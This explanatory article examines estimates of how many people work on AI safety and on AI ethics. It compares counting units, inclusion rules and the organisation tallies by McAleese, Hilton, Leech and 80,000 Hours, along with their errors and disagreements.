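# How many researchers work on AI safety, and how many on AI ethics and fairness

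## What is counted: people, working time and the two fields

AI safety and AI ethics are neighbouring fields of research and policy work on the harms that artificial intelligence can cause. AI safety is work on preventing misalignment (a system pursuing goals other than the ones its makers intended), misuse, loss of control and other severe harms from highly capable AI. It includes technical work, such as alignment, interpretability and model evaluation, as well as governance, policy, strategy and advocacy. AI ethics is work on the harms that AI systems cause to people and groups, including work on fairness, accountability, transparency and privacy. Neither field has a register of members, so figures such as 400 people or 1,100 full-time equivalents for AI safety are estimates. They depend heavily on which unit the estimators chose and whom they counted.

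### The two fields

Both fields took firm shape in the mid-2010s, as *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) recounts. AI safety began with alignment, the problem of making a system behave as people intend, and drew on Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky's arguments that a machine with general intelligence could threaten humanity's existence. AI ethics grew out of older research on how algorithms affect society. It grew faster once systems in everyday use began to cause documented harms.

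Researchers in the two fields write mostly about different subjects. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares 1,770 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers. The ethics papers dealt mostly with discrimination and exclusion, and above all with bias in automated decisions. They also covered injustice and facial recognition, which hardly came up in the safety papers. The safety papers dealt most often with badly specified systems, and also with models that nobody can adequately monitor and models that fail on unfamiliar inputs. Both sets of papers covered some of the same subjects, including explainability, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance.

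AI ethics has had its own conferences since 2018: the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh added papers from 35 laboratories and from individual researchers to an existing collection. Their list, which gives a fair idea of where safety researchers work, includes companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind), non-profits such as Redwood Research, university groups such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI, and a government body, the UK AI Security Institute. AI ethics has stronger academic roots, though by 2022 the Montreal AI Ethics Institute was describing fairness research as having moved from a mainly academic pursuit into the mainstream. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers from across both fields, of whom 66 worked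 or studied at universities, 18 at non-profits, 7 in industry and 2 in government. They warn that industry is thinly represented in their sample.

A typical researcher in technical AI safety might work at an AI company, looking for patterns inside a language model that accompany some unwanted behaviour and checking whether suppressing them stops the behaviour. A typical researcher in AI ethics might work at a university, comparing the error rates for men and women in a system that screens job applicants and working out which measure of fairness the system ought to meet.

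Some people work in both fields. Bo and five colleagues are academics with a background in human–computer interaction, responsible AI and systems safety, and three of the six report that they also engage with technical AI safety. In the team's survey, 77 of the 93 respondents placed themselves in more than one research area, but this is limited evidence of overlap between the two fields. The areas on offer were technical, sociotechnical, governance and normative, so a person who ticked "technical" and "governance" could be working on AI safety alone. Most respondents also came from a conference intended to bring the two communities together, so they may not be typical. The survey establishes that some people work in both fields, but co-authorship records are needed to estimate their share of the whole.

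### Three units

A headcount is the number of people who work in a field, however much of their time they spend on it. A full-time equivalent (FTE) is one person's full working time for a year, so two people working half time make one FTE. An author count is the number of distinct people who, in a given period, wrote papers classed in a field.

Official statisticians have used the first two units for decades. The OECD's *Frascati Manual* (2015), the international guide to statistics on research and development, defines both. UNESCO's *Goal 9*, drawing on the manual, defines a person's FTE as the hours actually spent on research in a period divided by the hours conventionally worked in that period. Statistical offices simplify this in practice. *Personell (R&D)*, from Eustat, the Basque Country's statistical office, counts anyone who spends at least 90% of the working day on research as full-time,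 and people between roughly 10% and 90% as part-time. The office then adds the part-timers' fractions to the number of full-timers.

An invented university department of ten people shows how much a count can depend on the unit used. Over one year, its members divide their time as follows.

| Members | Share of working time on AI safety | Headcount | FTE | Authors of a safety paper that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
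| Two researchers | All of it | 2 | 2.0 | 2 |
| Four professors | A quarter each | 4 | 1.0 | 1 |
| One project manager | All of it | 1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Two statisticians | About one week each | 2 | 0.04 | 2 |
| One roboticist | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **9** | **about 4** | **5** |

The same department has nine people in AI safety by headcount, four by full-time equivalent (FTE) and five by authorship. Each figure is correct, and a newspaper could print any of them as "the number of AI safety researchers". Headcount and FTE differ most for the professors, who make up almost half of the headcount but a quarter of the working time. The statisticians add very little to the FTE total but are two of the five authors, because a week's help with the data was enough to put their names on a paper. The project manager is never an author. With a minimum of 10% of working time, as at Eustat, the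 statisticians would drop out and the headcount would fall from nine to seven.

FTE measures effort, so it suits a funder asking how much work a problem receives. It is the hardest unit to obtain, because someone has to know how each person spends the week. Where a region has only headcounts, UNESCO estimates the FTE from them, and people who count AI safety staff from websites have to make a similar guess. A headcount is better for judging the size of a community, for example when planning a conference. Anyone can repeat an author count from public records, but the result depends on the period chosen, because a five-year count includes everyone who published once and then left. An author count also misses work that never becomes a paper, which matters more for AI safety than for AI ethics. Safety researchers often discuss their newest results in blog posts, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left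 out of their collection because the posts seldom have usable records of authorship and similar details.

Adding the two fields' headcounts double-counts anyone who works in both. Someone who divides the year equally between alignment and fairness adds one to each field's headcount but half to each field's FTE, so the FTE total counts them as one person.

Countries that use the same manual can still count differently. Eurostat (2026), the statistical office of the European Union, notes that some countries include only a research unit's own employees in the headcount, while others add outside contributors. It also separates researchers from the wider class of research personnel, which includes managers, technicians and clerical staff, and from canteen and security staff, who are not counted. Whether the invented project manager is "in AI safety" is a similar question about whom to count. Ayan,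 Haak and Ginther (2021), in *Counting Researchers*, start with a UNESCO figure of 7.8 million FTE researchers worldwide in 2013 and point out that any such number depends on assumptions about training, discipline, employer and output.

### The inclusion rule

Those assumptions make up the inclusion rule, the stated or unstated test of which people or organisations an estimator counts. For AI safety, the choice of rule can matter more than the unit. The clearest example is the work of the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that tracks research through large collections of academic articles.

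ETO found no widely accepted standard for what counts as AI safety research, so it wrote its own, which it calls "broad by design". Its definition covers research that focuses on making AI systems perform their intended functions, with minimal adverse side effects, under real-world conditions. Some AI ethics research qualifies because of how ETO interprets "intended functions". When the makers of a system do not state their intentions, as is often the case, ETO assumes that they intend nothing a reasonable outsider would condemn. For example, the designers of a credit-scoring algorithm presumably do not mean it to discriminate illegally against applicants, so discrimination counts as a failure of the system and a paper on reducing it counts as safety research. ETO accordingly lists undesired bias, and building specific conceptions of fairness into AI systems, among the topics that ordinarily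 qualify, alongside alignment and the monitoring and control of AI.

To apply the definition at scale, CSET staff labelled a sample of articles by hand. ETO then wrote rough automatic rules, many based on keywords, and kept those that were right about at least 74% of the articles they picked out. It used the labels from these rules to train a classifier, which sorted all the English-language AI articles in the collection. The classifier makes mistakes, and ETO asks readers to treat the totals as estimates.

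ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* counted about 30,000 AI safety articles between 2017 and 2022, or about 2% of all AI research. The notable clusters (groups of related papers) included data poisoning and the detection of unfamiliar inputs, as well as algorithmic fairness and gender bias. The "AI safety" figure therefore includes much of what the FAccT community would call its own work. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* raised the total to about 45,000 for 2018 to 2023. The tables for 2019 to 2024 on ETO's *AI safety* page imply roughly 56,000, since the 11,829 articles with an American author make up 21% of the total.

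The tables count articles, not people, and no fixed ratio converts one into the other. They do show what kind of population a broad counting rule includes. The ten companies with the most articles include IBM, Amazon, Tencent and Robert Bosch, a German engineering firm and car-parts supplier, but not Anthropic or OpenAI. Ranking by volume favours large firms with many publishing scientists, including some, such as Bosch, that few people have in mind when they speak of "the AI safety community".

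ETO's rule is broad, but it covers only part of each field. Arguments about what fairness ought to mean do not ordinarily qualify, and neither does most work on privacy-preserving machine learning, which leaves out a good part of AI ethics. Public policy research is also less likely to qualify, which leaves out much of non-technical AI safety.

Different selection rules pick out different research, even when researchers at the same centre apply them. The CSET brief *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) covered robustness, interpretability and reward learning (teaching a system what people want from it), with no separate area for fairness. Autumn Toney and Emelia Probasco searched for "trustworthy AI", using keywords from the risk framework of NIST, the American standards agency. ETO's *Who cares about trust?* reports that they found 18 clusters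 with 29,858 articles over five years. ETO's own safety total at the time was almost the same, but the two sets only partly overlap.

80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers with a large social benefit, uses a much narrower rule. *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working on reducing AI risk* counts only people working directly to reduce the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, and gives a separate figure for people in complementary roles. This rule excludes a researcher who checks hiring software for bias and a Bosch engineer who makes a car's vision system more robust. It includes strategy research, governance research and advocacy if they aim to reduce that risk. 80,000 Hours classifies work by its purpose, whereas ETO classifies it by subject matter, and an outsider cannot always tell the purpose from a job title or an abstract.

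Suppose the two full-time researchers in the invented department study gender bias in hiring software, while the four professors study international agreements to prevent a loss of control over AI. Under ETO's rule, the researchers count and the professors probably do not. Under the 80,000 Hours rule, the reverse is true. The narrow 80,000 Hours rule then gives the larger headcount, four against two, while ETO's broad rule gives the larger FTE, two against one, so a total is hard to interpret without its unit and its rule.

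### Why people count

Advocates of work on catastrophic risk use the numbers to argue that the problem is neglected, so one more person can make an unusually large difference. *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, an earlier profile by 80,000 Hours, compared around 300 people working on the problem and about $50 million of spending in 2020 with the billions spent on making AI more capable. The discussion of *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, the source of the figure of 1,100, makes the same point by comparing the field with climate work, where the United Kingdom alone had an estimated 690,900 full-time equivalents in green jobs in 2023.

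Critics say that concern about catastrophic AI risk diverts attention from harms that are already happening. *Gender is the missing frontier at the UK’s AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the British foreign-policy institute Chatham House, argued that alarm about catastrophe distracts from the everyday risks that women and marginalised genders face from technology. Applied to staffing, the objection is that work on catastrophic risk draws talent away from work on present harms. On that view, the size of AI safety matters chiefly in relation to the size of AI ethics.

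## Tallies of AI safety organisations

An organisation tally is an estimate made by listing organisations, assigning each a number of relevant staff, and adding up the numbers. Stephen McAleese produced the AI safety figures of 400 people and 1,100 FTEs this way. He posted them in 2022 and September 2025 on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two discussion sites popular with people who worry about catastrophic risks from AI. Readers questioned many of his entries and he answered most of their questions, so much is known about how he reached the numbers.

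### Counts from the 2010s

In the 2010s the field was small enough for one person to list its researchers by name. In September 2018 a participant in an online discussion of the field's size had a spreadsheet of 37 researchers who focused on safety, most of them concerned with artificial general intelligence and at PhD level or above. The 37 did not include researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit founded in 2000. The participant also counted another 38 people who spent part of their time on safety.

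Even a single group was hard to count. Another participant put the Berkeley branch of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the equivalent of 8 to 11 alignment researchers in 2018. The number changed during the year because new doctoral students arrived in August and some summer interns stayed on. The discussion had started from a wish to compare the number of people working on safety with the number working to make AI more capable. A third participant suggested 10,000 for the latter, give or take a factor of ten.

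Other figures for the period are recollections or rules of thumb. In 2022, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, estimated that there were about 100 AI safety researchers, based on about ten groups with about ten researchers each. He put the number in 2017 at about 30. One reader of *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, McAleese's second count, remembered at most 30 people doing research on existential risk from AI in 2015.

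McAleese's chart shows about 50 FTEs for 2015, which he agreed with that reader is too high. He had assigned each organisation its current staff count for every year since its founding. For example, his 2025 table lists 30 technical safety FTEs at Google DeepMind, which was founded in 2010, so the chart includes 30 for 2010 too. For the 2010s, the lists and memories of people who were there are better evidence than his chart.

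### The 2022 count

McAleese's first count is now out of date, though 80,000 Hours reused its data for a later estimate. He defined AI safety as work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, which excluded work on AI bias and the safety of self-driving cars. He included scientists, engineers and analysts as researchers, and counted them in full-time equivalents (FTEs).

He then listed 21 technical organisations and 12 non-technical ones and estimated the staff of each. He considered web pages that named an organisation's researchers the best source, followed by someone who worked there, and he trusted LinkedIn's employee figures least. For DeepMind and OpenAI, he also counted distinct authors of safety publications. He gave each organisation a best guess and a 95% interval. For example, he estimated 12 for Redwood Research, with a range of 10 to 20, and 20 for DeepMind, with a range of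 5 to 60.

The technical guesses add up to 277 and the non-technical ones to 86. McAleese rounded these to 300 and 100, giving the familiar total of 400.

His range for the technical total, 99 to 558, is wider than his own guesses imply, because he added up all the lower bounds and then all the upper bounds. The total could reach 558 only if he had underestimated every organisation by the largest plausible amount. If the errors were independent, many would cancel. The distance from the total to each bound would then be roughly the square root of the sum of the squared distances for the separate rows. That gives a range of roughly 200 to 375, about 74 below the total and 97 above it. The errors were probably not independent, since one person made all the guesses from the same kinds of source, so a fair range lies somewhere between these two ranges.

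The largest technical entry was "Other", a row of 80 people, with an interval of 15 to 150, for independent researchers, students and participants in training programmes. McAleese first estimated the number of independent researchers from authors on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical alignment research. A reader looked up the year's most prominent authors and found that several already worked at organisations elsewhere in the table. McAleese then looked up everyone who had posted in about six months and kept only those not covered by another entry. For non-technical work, he similarly checked the 45 or so researchers who listed "AI governance" on their Google Scholar profiles, and found about eight who did not work at an organisation on his list.

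Readers' comments led McAleese to change many other entries. He had counted 15 people across two organisations that had no full-time non-technical researchers, and he removed both. He also cut CHAI from 30 to 25 and MIRI from 15 to 10. One reader, who claimed inside knowledge of CSET, the Georgetown research centre, put its safety-focused researchers at well under 10. McAleese kept his figure of 10 because CSET had published more than 20 pieces that year and about half seemed to concern AI governance. The disagreement was never settled. The same reader thought the total for non-technical researchers should be about 55, rather than the 93 in the table at that point. The field is so small that a few judgements about what a policy centre's staff work on could change the total by a third.

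### The 2025 count

For the second count, McAleese started again with a longer list. He found organisations using Google Search and Gemini Deep Research, a Google tool that searches the web and reports what it finds. He also had data from Ryan Kidd of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. He says he then visited the organisations' websites himself and did not take staff numbers from the AI tool. For each organisation, he looked at its team page, LinkedIn, and its publications and their contributors. The final number was, in his words, "an intuitive guess based on this information".

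Most staff at large companies don't work on AI safety, so McAleese read the published research agendas and estimated the size of the teams that worked full-time on technical safety or interpretability. For policy centres with a wide remit, he guessed what fraction of the staff worked on AI safety.

The first published version listed 70 technical entries with 645 FTEs, 620 of them still active, and 45 non-technical entries with 489 FTEs. McAleese rounded these to 600 and 500. Corrections have since reduced the active technical figure to 604. The table below shows every organisation with at least 25 FTEs across his two lists.

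| Organisation | Kind | Technical FTEs | Non-technical FTEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Government body that tests AI models | 50 | 25 |
| European AI Office | EU regulator | – | 50 |
| Anthropic | AI company | 40 | – |
| Google DeepMind | AI company | 30 | 10 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | Policy research centre | – | 40 |
| METR | Non-profit that tests AI models | 31 | – |
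| Apart Research | Research and training non-profit | 30 | – |
| Goodfire | Interpretability company | 29 | – |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | University research centre | – | 25 |
| OpenAI | AI company | 15 | 10 |
| Epoch AI | Forecasting and data non-profit | 5 | 20 |

These eleven organisations have 410 of the roughly 1,090 FTEs, while 38 of the 66 active technical entries have five or fewer each. Missing one of these small groups would hardly change the total, but doubling the estimate for Anthropic would add as much as a dozen of them combined.

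Unlike the first count, the second gives no intervals and has no row for people outside the listed organisations, though two individual researchers have their own rows. Without its "Other" row, the 2022 technical total would have been 197. The second count also has no written definition of AI safety. When readers asked, McAleese said that the technical list covered alignment, security, interpretability and model evaluation, and so included misuse as well as misalignment. He counted organisations that focused on, or contributed significantly to, research on the safety of artificial general intelligence or non-technical work such as governance and advocacy.

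Because of that test, the later count seems to include organisations that the first one left out. Twelve of its non-technical organisations, with a total of 123 FTEs in 2025, existed by 2022 according to McAleese's founding dates but were missing from the earlier table. They include the Future Society, the AI Objectives Institute and the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance. The non-technical total in 2022 was 86. Part of the difference between the two counts therefore comes from which organisations McAleese knew about and was willing to include.

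### Errors in the list

The 70 technical rows of the first version add up to 649, four more than the stated 645. A larger mistake was listing Apart Research twice, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40. When a reader asked whether the two rows separated core staff from hackathon volunteers, McAleese said the duplication was an error and replaced both rows with a single row of 30.

The corrected rows add up to 629 FTEs. Three of them, with 25 FTEs in total, describe work that ended in 2024: the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, Sam Bowman's group at New York University, and MIRI's technical research. Removing them leaves the 604. MIRI still exists and is on the non-technical list with five FTEs for advocacy. The post's text does not fully reflect these changes. It still gives 70 technical organisations, though there are now 69, and 49 non-technical organisations with 500 FTEs, though the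 table shows 45 with 489.

These slips make little difference to a figure that McAleese rounds to 600. The guessed staff counts for individual organisations matter more. On the non-technical list, 29 of the 45 entries are multiples of five, while exact counts would produce about nine. An entry of 15 probably means between 10 and 20 people.

Classification affects the total more than arithmetic does, at least on the non-technical side. The list includes the AI Now Institute in New York and the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, with 15 FTEs each, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, with 25. Many people would place all three in AI ethics, since much of their work concerns the effects of AI and data on people and society today. Together they account for 55 of the 489 non-technical FTEs, or 11%. Anyone comparing McAleese's total with a count of AI ethics institutes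 has to remove these three from one of the two counts to avoid counting the same staff twice.

Including them also makes it harder to decide where the list should end. In the discussion of *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a member of CHAI pointed out that universities have "responsible AI" initiatives, such as one at Carnegie Mellon, which might also belong on the list, depending on the definition. If AI Now qualifies, there seems to be little reason to exclude these initiatives.

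### Missing people and overstated centres

The same member of CHAI objected more fundamentally that McAleese had counted the people at AI safety organisations, who are fewer than the people working on AI safety. He said many researchers do safety work at organisations that don't describe themselves as AI safety organisations. He knew this was true of academic technical research, his own field, and expected it to be true elsewhere. He accepted that some employees of safety organisations don't work on safety, but thought the researchers McAleese had missed outnumbered them.

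McAleese agreed, giving the example of someone who calls herself a language-model researcher and divides her time between ordinary benchmarking and new alignment methods. She is not in his table, though by the definition of an FTE she should count as a fraction of one. He said he might add a category for such people. The CHAI member replied that the table also omits some researchers who spend nearly all their time on safety but neither call themselves safety researchers nor belong to a safety organisation.

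In early 2024, replying to a forum question about the claim that only 400 people work in AI safety, McAleese wrote that safety work in academia had probably grown faster than the new organisations, so the true number could be much higher. His 2025 list includes about fifteen university groups, with roughly 130 FTEs, but these are mostly laboratories whose leaders are well known in the AI safety community, such as Jacob Steinhardt and David Krueger. A professor with two doctoral students working on robustness and no connection to that community would be easy to miss.

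Publication records suggest that many people work on AI safety outside the organisations dedicated to it. One online tracker of AI safety papers found 954 from 2026, and only 150 of them involved an organisation or funder from the dedicated safety community. Paper counts are an imperfect measure of how many researchers there are, and the tracker may define safety more loosely than McAleese does. Still, such a low proportion implies that a list of dedicated organisations misses a large part of the field.

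The list's clearest geographical gap is China. The only technical entry with an obvious Chinese affiliation is Yaodong Yang's group at Peking University, with 10 FTEs. The CHAI member noted that the list omitted even Chinese groups with AI safety in their names, such as a Beijing institute for safety and "superalignment". McAleese asked for suggestions of organisations to add.

Readers also knew of policy organisations that McAleese had not found, including Good Ancestors, Pour Demain and the Centre for Future Generations. One reader thought the list was missing dozens of organisations that do at least some AI safety work. McAleese had never come across the ones they named, and he promised to add them. These omissions show that web searches can miss parts of a field, since they work best for finding organisations that already use the searcher's vocabulary.

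People with inside knowledge of the listed organisations thought some of McAleese's numbers were too low and others too high. He gave CHAI 10 FTEs, while a member of CHAI estimated 18. The member also warned that counting the people on the centre's website would give too high a number, because not all of them work on AI safety. Three years earlier, McAleese had put CHAI at 25, which is above the member's estimate.

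McAleese's count of 25 FTEs at the Leverhulme Centre was too high. One of the centre's staff explained that the 25 covered a very broad range of work on governance, ethics and the humanities, perhaps a quarter of which concerned the risks from very advanced AI. That would be about six FTEs. McAleese's 2022 figure for the centre was four, so most of the apparent increase comes from counting more of the existing staff. The same person expected similar overcounting at other broad institutes, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute. McAleese replied that he had tried to guess the relevant fraction at each organisation, might have guessed too high in some cases, and could lower the Leverhulme figure.

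McAleese's figures for the AI companies look too low. One reader believed that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, compared with his figure of 30, and another was surprised at how few he gave Anthropic. McAleese conceded that both companies had grown quickly and that his figures might be out of date. He also acknowledged that counting only full-time teams may leave out many employees who do safety work some of the time. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports that the business-intelligence firm Glass.ai identified 119 safety staff at Anthropic, compared with McAleese's 40, though it used a much looser test. McAleese's non-technical list gives DeepMind and OpenAI 10 FTEs each and Anthropic none, which cannot be right because Anthropic has a policy team. McAleese said he would include more of the companies.

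### The 2026 mapping for MATS

MATS commissioned a larger tally in the spring of 2026. A contractor spent several weeks trying to find every organisation that works on AI safety in any way, including research, policy and training, and to establish or estimate its headcount and annual spending. The contractor described the work in *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026) but left the totals for MATS to publish in a formal report later in the year. Until they appear, McAleese's count of September 2025 remains the most recent organisation tally with a public total.

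The contractor's remarks on individual organisations already help to check McAleese's table. McAleese lists 10 FTEs for the China AI Safety and Development Association, but the contractor says it has no staff and is a network through which existing Chinese institutions advise their government and represent China abroad. If so, those 10 FTEs either do not exist or belong to the member institutions. McAleese's list also omits Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington policy group with 34 employees, and the Alliance for Secure AI Action, which has nine. Only two non-technical entries on the list are larger than Americans for Responsible Innovation.

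The contractor also ran into problems that affect any tally of this kind. Some people appeared on several organisations' team pages. Nick Fitz, for example, was listed in a senior position at four organisations, because he had helped to fund many of them and had taken on advisory or leadership roles as a result. Adding up the people listed on each website would count him four times. Tallies can also leave out contractors, and the contractor noted that he himself was not counted anywhere.

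Other organisations spend only part of their time on AI safety. Non-Trivial, which supports young researchers, also covers biosecurity, climate and global health, and devotes an estimated 10% to 25% of its effort to AI. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative handles expenses for 26 research groups and pays living stipends to some researchers, but many of its projects are unrelated to AI. Counting everyone it pays would double-count people whose own groups are on the list, while counting only its office staff would omit some researchers who have no other employer. The contractor expects these mixed cases to become much more common as AI safety becomes an ordinary concern of general-purpose organisations. Many websites also have a statement of purpose and a contact address but no sign of activity, so an estimator has to decide whether anyone is behind them.

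### Which way the errors run

One reader of the 2025 post tried to estimate the undercount from McAleese's revisions. McAleese's first count implied fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, and his second implied more than 100 for the same year. The reader's explanation was that McAleese keeps discovering people who had already been working for years. If that is still happening, the reader calculated, the true total could be 50% to 100% higher than the current count. For technical researchers, that would mean about 900 to 1,200 FTEs instead of 604.

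The inference is reasonable, but the percentage is unreliable because McAleese also changed how he estimated past staff numbers. In 2022 he assumed that an organisation grew steadily from its founding to its present size, whereas in 2025 he assumed that it had always been its present size. A group founded in 2015 that has 10 staff today would be counted as having about one person in 2015 under the old assumption and 10 under the new one. That change alone would raise the 2016 figure considerably. McAleese gave both the new assumption and a longer list of organisations as reasons for the revision, and nobody has separated their effects.

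A more direct approach is to correct the entries for which there is specific evidence. On the technical side, using the insiders' figures for CHAI and DeepMind adds about 18 FTEs. Restoring the row for unaffiliated researchers at its 2022 size would add up to 80 more, although some of them may now be counted under MATS or another entry. These corrections bring the total to about 700, before any allowance for Anthropic, China or academics without the AI safety label. The known overcounts are small. The duplicate entry for Apart is gone, and the remaining candidates are entries such as MATS, where some of the 20 FTEs may run the programme rather than do research. The technical figure of 600 is very probably too low, even on McAleese's own understanding of AI safety, mainly because of the academics it misses.

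The non-technical figure could be too high or too low. Removing AI Now, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Leverhulme Centre subtracts 55 FTEs, and removing the Chinese association subtracts another 10. Including the two American groups from the 2026 mapping adds 43, for a total of 467. Anthropic's policy staff and the policy organisations that readers named would raise the total further. However, the European AI Office, the largest non-technical entry at 50 FTEs, enforces a law that covers far more than catastrophic risk. How many of its officials work on AI safety depends on the same judgement about purpose that McAleese and his readers disagreed on for CSET in 2022. Counting that office differently could change the total by more than adding all the missing groups that readers named.

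## Combined estimates and community surveys

A tally by organisation misses anyone whose employer is not on the list. Some estimators have tried to include these people by averaging several methods or adding a share of academics, and others have surveyed the community directly. Their totals for AI safety range from about 400 people to "a few thousand". Much of the spread comes from differences in the estimates' dates and in whom they count, and several of the figures are based on the same tally.

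### Hilton's estimate for 80,000 Hours

*How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (Hilton, 2023) explains why 80,000 Hours raised its estimate from 300 FTEs to around 400. The estimate is now out of date, but Hilton described his method in unusual detail. Following the organisation's rule, he counted only direct work on existential risk, so he left out people still training for such work and engineers whose systems might help safety researchers but were built mainly for another purpose. He also left out work that reduces the risk only indirectly, including much of AI ethics and efforts to improve institutions or prevent war between great powers.

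Hilton made three estimates. The first used AI Watch, a database of people and organisations in the field. For each organisation, he looked at how many staff and researchers the database listed and judged how many FTEs fitted his rule. The result could be too low or too high, since the database might lack some organisations, count some people twice or still include people who had left. The second estimate adapted a model by Gavin Leech that adds a share of academic research. For the third, Hilton started from McAleese's 2022 tally, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, and moved a few organisations between categories.

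Each estimate came with a 90% interval, a range that the estimator believes has a 90% chance of containing the true value.

| Starting point | Technical FTEs: mean (90% interval) | Governance and strategy FTEs: mean (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| AI Watch | 196 (76–536) | 151 (51–359) |
| Leech's model | 580 (125–1,848) | 100 (48–268) |
| McAleese's 2022 tally | 267 (110–552) | 81 (36–193) |

Hilton combined them with a geometric mean, which for three numbers is the cube root of their product:

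- Technical: (196 × 580 × 267)^(1/3) ≈ 312
- Governance and strategy: (151 × 100 × 81)^(1/3) ≈ 107

The geometric means sum to 419, which he published as "around 400", with about three quarters of the people in technical research. Ordinary averages of the same figures would have given about 460, because they give more weight to a single very high estimate. Including Leech's model to allow for academics raised the total by roughly 80, from about 340.

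For the interval, he assumed that the distributions were approximately lognormal, so the true number is as likely to be less than half the central figure as more than twice it. The geometric means of the lower bounds and of the upper bounds give ranges of about 100 to 820 for technical work and 45 to 265 for governance. If the errors in these two estimates are independent, their sum has a 90% interval of about 180 to 970, which is fairly close to his published range of 200 to 1,000.

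This calculation does not narrow the range as averaging three independent measurements would. That seems right, because the same person decided what counted as relevant work in all three estimates, so a mistake in that decision would affect all of them. Hilton says that his interval also covers uncertainty about the definition, so part of the gap between 200 and 1,000 reflects different reasonable readings of "working directly on the problem".

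AI Watch and McAleese's tally give almost the same total, 347 and 348, but this is partly luck, because AI Watch includes nearly twice as many people in governance.

The 400 excludes supporting staff. To estimate their number, Hilton calculated the ratio of researchers to all staff at each organisation with enough data in AI Watch, then applied the average ratio to the field. This gave a mean of 770 FTEs in complementary roles, with a 90% interval of 2 to 2,357. Because the interval is so wide, the rounded figure of 800 that 80,000 Hours published is little more than a guess.

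This work took him about two days, compared with three or four hours for the earlier figure of 300. He stopped there because he thought the problem was highly neglected whether 300 or 400 people worked on it, so more precision would not change anyone's decisions. That reasoning depends on how many people the problem needs. When a reader asked Hilton whether the field should grow to 500 people or to 500,000, McAleese replied in 2025 that a few thousand full-time equivalents looked like the minimum. If he is right, it matters much more whether the field has 400 people or already has a few thousand.

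### Adding a share of academia

Hilton got more than twice as many technical FTEs from Leech's model as from either of the other sources because the model starts from academia as a whole. Leech (2020) estimated in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* that 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI. Even if only a tiny share of them did relevant work, that share would be large compared with a field of a few hundred people.

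To find the share, he split academic AI research into work on making systems more capable and work on the safety of current systems. Some capability research also serves short-term safety. Robustness is an example, since a system that random noise can break is both less useful and less safe. Some short-term safety research, in turn, may help with the long-term problem of controlling artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The relevant share is then

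SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

where C is the share of AI work on capabilities, S is the share on short-term safety, CS is the part of capabilities work that overlaps with short-term safety, and SL is the part of short-term safety that overlaps with long-term safety.

With invented values of 90% for C, 5% for S, 5% for CS and 10% for SL, the formula gives a relevant share of 0.95%, or 855 of 90,000 academics. Raising SL to 20% doubles the result to 1,710. Nobody has measured SL, and two informed people could easily disagree about it by a factor of ten. Leech says his averages are "not to be trusted" and invites readers to put in their own numbers. Hilton's interval from the model is accordingly the widest of the three for technical work, with an upper bound almost 15 times the lower.

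A small share would still be enough to explain Hilton's result. His technical figure from Leech's model is 313 FTEs higher than the one from McAleese's tally. If all 313 were academic computer scientists, they would be about a third of one per cent of Leech's total.

Leech was trying to show that academia contributes to safety on a similar scale to the dedicated community, so he also assumed that a unit of work in an adjacent field is 80% less effective than a unit of work aimed explicitly at AGI. With the first set of invented percentages, this would reduce 855 academics to the equivalent of 171. The result measures usefulness, so it cannot be compared with a headcount or an FTE total.

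Most of the readers who objected thought the discount was too small. One gave about a 30% chance that Leech was roughly right, but thought that alignment needs focused attention and that research with another aim would seldom help with the core problems. Another was unsure whether researchers who are unaware of the existential risk lose 10% of their usefulness or 98%. A third compared the argument to saying that animal welfare is not neglected because so many academics study animals. In contrast, a reader who worked on deploying AI in hospitals said the model left out a lot of safety work in industry, where companies have strong commercial reasons to make their systems robust. Leech concluded that "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound".

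These objections concern both who belongs in the field and how useful they are. Leech counts any work that helps solve the control problem, whatever its purpose, and his list of relevant research areas includes parts of algorithmic fairness, so some of the academics in his total would also appear in a count of AI ethics researchers. Hilton wanted only direct work, so he adjusted the academic share to fit his narrower rule and added an allowance for relevant academics outside computer science. Because he applied this rule to a very large population, small changes in how strictly he applied it would move his figure of 580 by hundreds.

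### Later figures from 80,000 Hours

Since Hilton's estimate, 80,000 Hours has published several larger figures. Its career guide, *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)*, puts the number of people researching AI alignment and control at "probably around 1,000". (Control means safeguards that prevent disaster even if a system is misaligned.) The supporting footnote cites McAleese's 2025 total of 1,100, so this is not independent evidence. The guide also overstates what his total supports, since only 600 of the 1,100 FTEs are technical, and even those cover more than alignment and control.

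In *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, an 80,000 Hours article from February 2026, Qureshi (2026) agrees with McAleese's critics that 1,100 may be an undercount. She estimates that "a few thousand people" focus on the most important risks from AGI, including loss of control, the seizure of power by small groups, and AI-assisted weapons. The article shows no calculation for this figure. To argue that the field is small, Qureshi compares it with the Nature Conservancy, a single environmental charity with 3,000 to 4,000 employees.

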